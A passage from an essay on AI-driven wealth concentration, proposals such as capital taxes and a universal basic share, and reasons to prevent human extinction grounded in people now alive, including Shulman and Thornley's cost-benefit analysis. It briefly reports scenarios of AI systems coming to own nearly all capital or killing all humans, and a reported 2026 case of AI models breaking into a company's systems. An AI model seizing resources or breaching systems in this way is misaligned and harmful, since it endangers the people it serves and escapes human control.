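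Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would hurt the workers it is supposed to help. If investors insist on earning 4% after tax and the government takes half of their return, they will build only machines that earn at least 8% before tax. Workers will then have fewer machines and produce less, so their wages will fall. A worldwide tax would not prevent this, since investors could spend their money instead of saving it.

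Albrecht is describing a world in which many people still live on wages. His argument has force there if investors are as unwilling to accept lower returns as he assumes. Once wages hardly matter, people without capital lose little if wages fall and may gain a lot from the tax revenue. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth, but think less inequality is worth it. Albrecht also mentions Basil Halperin's point that governments could tax consumption or land instead. Trammell and Patel think a consumption tax would even out what people can spend but leave the ownership of machines as concentrated as before, and that for a long time a tax on natural resources could raise only about 5% of income.

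Other critics doubt that property would survive. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks it is contradictory to imagine that AI could be powerful enough to do everything while property law stayed stable. He considers an AI doomsday more likely than a world in which a few people hoard capital. In a comment under *Capital in the 22nd Century*, someone who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI systems will end up owning nearly all capital and humans almost none. On either view, everyone would be in danger, and today's investors would be wrong to expect their descendants to inherit the galaxies, as Patel put it.

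### A share of the profits

Wealth is already extremely concentrated, even though most people still live on wages. The World Inequality Lab's figures imply that the average person in the richest 0.001% is about 150,000 times as rich as the average person in the poorest half of humanity. In another article for Mint in 2026, Basu writes, citing the *World Inequality Report 2026*, that this group's wealth is growing faster than everyone else's.

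Basu argues that economists can no longer care only about poverty and dismiss inequality itself, as many have done. He expects factories full of robots to concentrate wealth further. He says a few technology billionaires already have unprecedented political influence, so a country could abolish poverty and still lose its democracy to them.

He therefore proposes going beyond a universal basic income to a universal basic share, which would give ordinary people part of the profits of the global economy. Suppose an owner receives €1 million a year in profits and everyone else receives a basic income of €10,000 each. If profits grow tenfold and the basic income stays the same, the owner's income rises from 100 to 1,000 times anyone else's. If everyone else receives a share of the profits instead, their income also grows tenfold and the ratio stays at 100.

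Basu would pay for this with wealth taxes. If one country acted alone, its capital might leave, so he wants an international agreement carried out by multilateral organisations. He points to the World Trade Organization and the International Labour Organization as arrangements that would have seemed impossible a hundred years ago. Neither has had to collect a tax from the world's richest people, though, and he admits that many details are missing.

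One missing detail is whether people would own their share or only receive payments. If a government could stop the payments, people would depend on the government, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Trammell and Patel prefer to redistribute capital itself because owners keep some power. But if people can sell their share, some will, and leave their children with nothing. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how much poor people can spend each year, to protect their heirs.

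### How permanent is permanent?

History gives good reason to doubt that inequality lasts by itself. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2022), Piketty's *A Brief History of Equality* documents that the world has become relatively more equal since the end of the eighteenth century. Project Syndicate's *Piketty vs. Piketty* describes how he contrasts the Gilded Age before the First World War, when people inherited most wealth and the rich dominated politics, with the decades after the Second World War, which some of the same people lived to see.

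Wars, taxes and revolutions helped reduce inequality in the past. But governments that fought the world wars needed millions of soldiers and workers, so they had reasons to give them votes, pensions and schools. If machines did the fighting and the work, a war might destroy some fortunes without giving anyone else more power. This history is therefore strong evidence that today's inequality won't be permanent, but weaker evidence about a society that no longer needs most of its people to fight or work.

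Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power through what they can destroy as well as what they produce. AI may make it easier to engineer a virus, and a government might have to share wealth with people who could make one. The commenter from *Gradual Disempowerment* objects that a virus threatens people more than it threatens a state that runs on machines, and that such a state might prefer to have fewer people around. If poor people could bargain only by threatening a pandemic, their way of resisting permanent inequality would also make extinction more likely.

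A foreign challenger may not help the people at the bottom either. After 1066 the Normans took most of England's land from its Anglo-Saxon lords, and the peasants went on working, now for Norman lords. There may also be no challenger, because Trammell and Patel think the country that attracts the most capital could eventually outgrow all the others combined. Other states then could not threaten it or force it to tax its rich.

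If each of the three conditions had a 30% chance of being met, the chance of all three would be under 3% if they were independent. But the same technology could bring about all of them, in which case the chance might be closer to 30%. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good way of estimating the real probabilities.

Even an order that met all three conditions might not last forever, because Thorstad's argument about extinction also applies to tyranny. If an order has a 10% chance of ending in each century, it will last ten centuries on average, and its chance of surviving for 10,000 years is about one in 38,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its chance of ending would have to stay below 0.007% a century. Rulers have to keep enforcing inequality, whereas extinction lasts without anyone maintaining it. Someone who wants to call inequality an existential risk therefore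 has to explain how its enforcement could become almost perfectly reliable, and so far the only attempts are the speculative arguments about AGI.

### The workers who are unfree now

Even if an inequality lasted a thousand years rather than forever, it would blight the lives of about forty generations. The argument about permanence extends the older concern about inequality to harms on this timescale. Rawls already held that each generation owes just institutions to its successors. If some choices made this century could close off those institutions for good, people who care about inequality have as much reason to think about the distant future as people who fear extinction.

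But if inequality matters because it could be permanent, then inequality that will end matters very little by comparison. Imagine a government that can afford either to free 100,000 workers from debt bondage or to lower the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one in a million. If 10^16 people would live under that dictatorship, the second choice spares ten billion of them in expectation, which is 100,000 times as many people as the first choice frees. By this reasoning, the workers get lower priority, as the child with malaria did when the alternative was to prevent extinction.

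The calculation also leaves out the reason the workers should be free, which is that their employer is wronging them by holding them to debts they can never repay. This is true even if the police will arrest him next week. A worker with one week of bondage left has no complaint about the long-term future, but she can still demand that he let her go today.

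## 2024 to 2026: extinction as a danger to people now alive

Anyone who would die in a catastrophe has a claim that does not depend on the distant future, just as a worker in debt bondage does. Bostrom and the longtermists who followed him had argued mainly from the number of future lives that extinction would prevent. By 2026, the best-known warnings about AI were about the deaths of people already alive, and philosophers had worked out several reasons to fear extinction that do not rely on counting possible future lives.

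### If nobody came after us

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean only that other people go on living after we die. He asks his audience to imagine knowing that they will live a normal life span but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their deaths. He expects that few of us would be indifferent, although we would not live to see it.

Part of our dismay would be for the people we love, who would die early. To set this aside, Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Everyone can live to old age, but no one will be born after them. Scheffler finds it plausible that people in such a world would become apathetic and lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. He calls this the afterlife conjecture.

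Cancer research shows how this might happen. A cure may be decades away, and even one found tomorrow would help people for only a short time. Scheffler thinks political activism and efforts to reform institutions are vulnerable in the same way. A woman who hopes her campaign will free her country from caste within three generations is relying on those generations being born. But Scheffler allows that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and a bonded worker's freedom would probably still matter to her.

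Scheffler also argues that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will be dead before long, and nobody treats this as a global emergency, but we would treat universal infertility as one. He considers the objection that we would only be worried about who would look after us in old age, but replies that infertility would still seem catastrophic even if robots could care for the last generation.

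Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, objects that the infertile world contains two losses, because its people will die and nobody will replace them. Suppose a hiker crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples is no disaster while she has the oranges, but losing the oranges as well would kill her. This doesn't show that oranges matter more to her than apples, because if she had lost the oranges first, losing the apples would have killed her. To compare our own survival with that of future people, we would also have to ask how we would feel about living on indefinitely with no successors.

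This defeats Scheffler's comparison, but not his claim that much of what we value depends on others living after us. The philosopher Susan Wolf disputes that claim. According to Hiller, she thinks people could still find value in their lives if they knew they were the last. Both sides are guessing, since nobody has been in that situation. Hiller recommends that philosophers work with social scientists to study how much we value future generations.

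If Scheffler is right, extinction would harm people who are alive before it happens, even if it killed none of them. In *A good exit*, Handfield considers this the most powerful reason to prolong the species. But the universe will not stay habitable forever, so some generation has to be the last, and delaying extinction passes the misfortune on to other people. Delay still benefits those who would otherwise have been last, and it does not make the later generation worse off, because they would never have lived without it. People therefore have this reason to prolong the species mostly for their own sake.

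### Wrongs to the living and the value of humanity

Extinction could also wrong people who are alive when it happens. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons it might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She assesses these using contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks rules nobody could reasonably reject. She concludes that only the harms to existing people count. If everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, humanity could die out without anyone doing wrong.

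Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that this kind of contractualism can give weight to people who might never exist. If they are right, Finneron-Burns needs a further argument for leaving those people out. The wrongs to living people would remain on her list either way.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value (it is valuable for its own sake), and trying to sustain it is the appropriate response. The second reason need not get stronger as the population grows. Someone who values the Welsh language wants it to have speakers, but needn't want as many as possible. Similarly, someone who values humanity can want it to last without thinking that ten billion people at a time would be ten times better than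 one billion.

It isn't obvious what would have to survive. In *‘Humanity’*, a later paper, Finneron-Burns doubts that most people take the word to mean all living humans. They seem to think of something more like a corporate body, as a football club is more than its current players. A reason to save the club is not a claim that any player has on us. So if Frick is right, we have a reason to prevent extinction that isn't a claim held by the living or by people not yet born. But a humanity divided forever into castes would still be humanity, and someone who shares Frick's view could ask how much of its value would be left.

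Torres sorts views about extinction into three groups according to how they judge the empty world:

- On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out.
- On further-loss views, having died out is an additional loss, for example of future happiness, of art or of science.
- On pro-extinctionist views, an empty world would be better than one in which humans continue to exist.

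Torres, a severe critic of longtermism, holds an equivalence view and wants strong efforts to prevent catastrophes that could kill everyone. Most pro-extinctionists also condemn killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, wants humanity to end by having no more children. Nearly everyone in these groups would therefore agree that it would be terrible if an AI system killed all humans next year. They would disagree much more about whether it would be bad if everyone stopped having children.

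Further-loss views can even make such an event look less bad. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include machines. If those machines went on to have a very good future, someone who cares only about the total value of the future might not count the event as an existential catastrophe, even though eight billion people had died.

### What it is worth to save the living

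Governments often decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, for example when considering a crash barrier on a motorway. Suppose a programme cuts everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points in a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States. It will save an expected 340,000 lives. If the government values each life saved at $10 million, the programme is worth $3.4 trillion.

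Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a more cautious calculation of this type. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for one caused by an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

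1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1.85% per decade. In a world of fewer than 9 billion people, at least five-ninths would die, so an American's risk of dying this way within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then list things the American government could do about it. It could develop vaccines against the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, and monitor wastewater for new pathogens. It could also take nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert and pay for research on AI safety. They expect all this to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

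That would lower each American's risk of death by five-ninths as much, or about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, it would save an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. American agencies discount benefits that come later. At 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate they normally use, the total falls to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

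Shulman and Thornley think other inputs are more reasonable, and these make the benefit far larger:

| | Cautious inputs | Preferred inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk of global catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| Value of each life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Total benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
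| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

None of this relies on the value of creating future people. About 80% of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. A cautious estimate of the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion, which is still enough for the programme to pass a cost-benefit test.

The weakest input is the reduction in risk, because nobody can check it. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The programme would have to lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to pass a cost-benefit test with the cautious values, but 0.025 points would be enough with the preferred value of a life and discount rate.

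Shulman and Thornley's case for preparing against pandemics is firmer because it rests on past experience. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and there has been about one pandemic that bad per century. Lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect this part of the programme to cost. Someone who thinks AI is harmless could support this part and reject the AI research, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the programme's $400 billion.

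In this calculation, extinction differs from other disasters only in how many people it kills. It would kill 9 billion people, while the smallest global catastrophe would kill 5 billion, so it would be 1.8 times as bad. The reason to prevent it is the same as the reason to build the crash barrier. Torres and others who hold an equivalence view would expect this.

The method also brings present inequality into the calculation. The value of a life depends on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, and poor people can't pay as much, even if they want to live just as much. If citizens of a poorer country with the same population would pay a tenth as much as Americans, the same 181,500 lives would be valued at about $65 billion, and the $400 billion programme would fail the cost-benefit test.

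### Where Shulman and Thornley would stop

Shulman and Thornley do not want governments to base policy on the longtermist calculation, which treats it as an overwhelming loss if future generations never exist. On that view, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would justify almost any sacrifice by living people. Governments might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and fund them by cutting pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would not accept this, and Shulman and Thornley think there are clear moral objections to imposing it on them.

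They also expect the extra spending to achieve little. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, making the overall risk 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, lowering the overall risk to 0.5%. Early detection might then halve the second, but that would remove only another 0.25 percentage points. The best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and once they are in place, less risk remains for the expensive ones to remove.

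Longtermists may still try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay for the sake of the distant future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should press the government only for policies that cost-benefit analysis and this willingness to pay can justify.

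Ord replied that longtermism need not demand so much. Many people believe everyone matters equally wherever they were born, without concluding that the rich must give up almost everything for foreigners. Similarly, someone can believe people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to the sacrifices a government may force on anyone. Ord had suggested that the world might eventually spend 1% of its yearly output on these risks, and he thought this was not very different from what Shulman and Thornley propose.

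One of the two answered that they had meant only the argument from the enormous number of possible future lives, and agreed that other longtermist arguments do not go too far. Ord's reply is a good defence of longtermists against the charge of fanaticism, but an official with a budget still needs a threshold for how much risk a programme must remove for each billion dollars it costs. The cost-benefit test provides that threshold, while the other longtermist arguments do not.

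### Who would die

How far extinction threatens people now alive depends on when it happens. About 130 million babies are born each year. In ten years that makes 1.3 billion, out of a population of perhaps 8.9 billion, so roughly 85% of the people a catastrophe would kill then are alive today. With similar assumptions about births and deaths, the share falls slowly at first:

| Catastrophe in | Share of victims alive today |
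|---|---|
| 10 years | about 85% |
| 25 years | about two-thirds |
| 50 years | about 40% |
| 120 years | almost none |

These rough figures count only people who would die in the catastrophe. Even a catastrophe fifty years away would kill billions of people who are already alive. If it were 120 years away, nearly all the victims would be people not yet born, so anyone trying to prevent it would be acting for future generations.

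But they would be future people who actually live, so someone who rejects the longtermist sum can still care about them.

### The warnings of 2026

In 2026 more people in the AI industry said publicly that AI might kill everyone, and others dismissed the idea. An opinion column in the Financial Express dates the escalation to July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed breaches of their own.

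According to the column, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said, "We really do believe AI could kill all humans." But "could" is compatible with one chance in two or one in a thousand. In September the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton whether the chance of AI killing humans was greater than 10%, and he seemed to find that reasonable.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense" and said there was "zero chance AI will end the world by 2030". He regards AI failures as engineering problems. President Trump called fears of rogue AI a hoax. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that people overstate the dangers, and that it would be worse if a single company or government controlled AI.

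Huang and Hinton disagree, but their figures are compatible, since the chance of catastrophe could be nil before 2030 and 10% over the following twenty years. Their motives don't show which of them is right. Nvidia profits when companies build more AI, while some investors suspect that the leading laboratories want a slowdown to protect their lead.

People also confuse these probabilities with predictions of when AGI will arrive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in July that it was just a few years away. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, published a much later median expert forecast of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's definition is demanding, since AGI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

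The risk of extinction from AGI depends on how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe, as well as on when it arrives. Ord's 10% estimate for AI combines a 50% chance that human-level AGI arrives within a century with a 20% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 but sees a 1% chance of disaster is less worried about extinction than someone who expects it in 2050 and sees a 20% chance.

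The date AGI arrives matters more for who would die than for how many. Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone dies when it arrives. If it arrives in 2030, the expected number of deaths is about 860 million, nearly all among people alive today. If it arrives in 2050, the expected number is about 970 million, roughly two-thirds of them among people alive today. The institute's later date would therefore give us more time to prepare, but extinction would still mainly threaten people alive today.

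### A risk nobody agreed to

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI laboratories were gambling with humanity's future. Unlike most gamblers, who risk their own money, a company that believes its product has a 1% chance of killing everyone and goes ahead anyway risks the lives of billions of people without asking them.

Concern about who makes such decisions predates the warnings of 2026. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that research on existential risk was unnecessarily tied to longtermism and relied on a moral outlook that few people share. They wanted the field to become more democratic. In 2023 Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson asked in *Science* on whose terms people were pursuing AI safety, and argued that technical work alone could not make AI safe.

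Every driver puts others at risk without asking, and nobody could drive if each person in the world had a veto. So the complaint about consent can't be that imposing such risks is always wrong. We accept traffic partly because most people who bear its risks also benefit from it, and because drivers have to follow safety rules and pay for the damage they cause.

Developing very capable AI may fail all of these conditions. The companies' owners could receive most of the profit, while everybody shares the danger. If everyone died, no court could make a company compensate anyone, so its owners can ignore most of the potential harm in advance. A 1% chance of death for 330 million Americans means 3.3 million expected deaths, a loss of about $23 trillion at the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, which no company has to include in its accounts.

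A defender of the companies could answer that AI may also cure diseases, and that people who would otherwise die of them have a claim too. A cancer patient might well accept a 1% risk for the chance of a cure, though her healthy neighbour might not. But even if some people would consent to the risk, that doesn't entitle a company to decide for the others.

Here the extinction concern gives the same type of reason as the concern about inequality, because a few people have power over everyone else and use it in a way that the others could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns's contractualism can explain why this is wrong without appealing to future generations. The complaint holds even if the gamble succeeds. A company that secretly exposed a town to a 1% chance of a fatal explosion would have wronged its residents even if nothing exploded.

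One reply is that this complaint is about who decides to take the risk, not how bad extinction would be. If the whole world accepted the same 1% risk in a fair referendum, the companies would no longer be imposing it on their own authority, but just as many people would die if things went wrong. If an asteroid posed the same risk, nobody would be imposing it, but people would have as much reason to want to survive.

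The complaint still matters, but the reply is correct, so someone who wants to prevent extinction may want different remedies from someone who objects to the companies' power. A treaty that let only one government build the most capable AI might reduce the danger while concentrating power even further, as Zuckerberg fears. A referendum might settle who decides without reducing the danger, which a five-year-old would share with everyone else despite having no vote.
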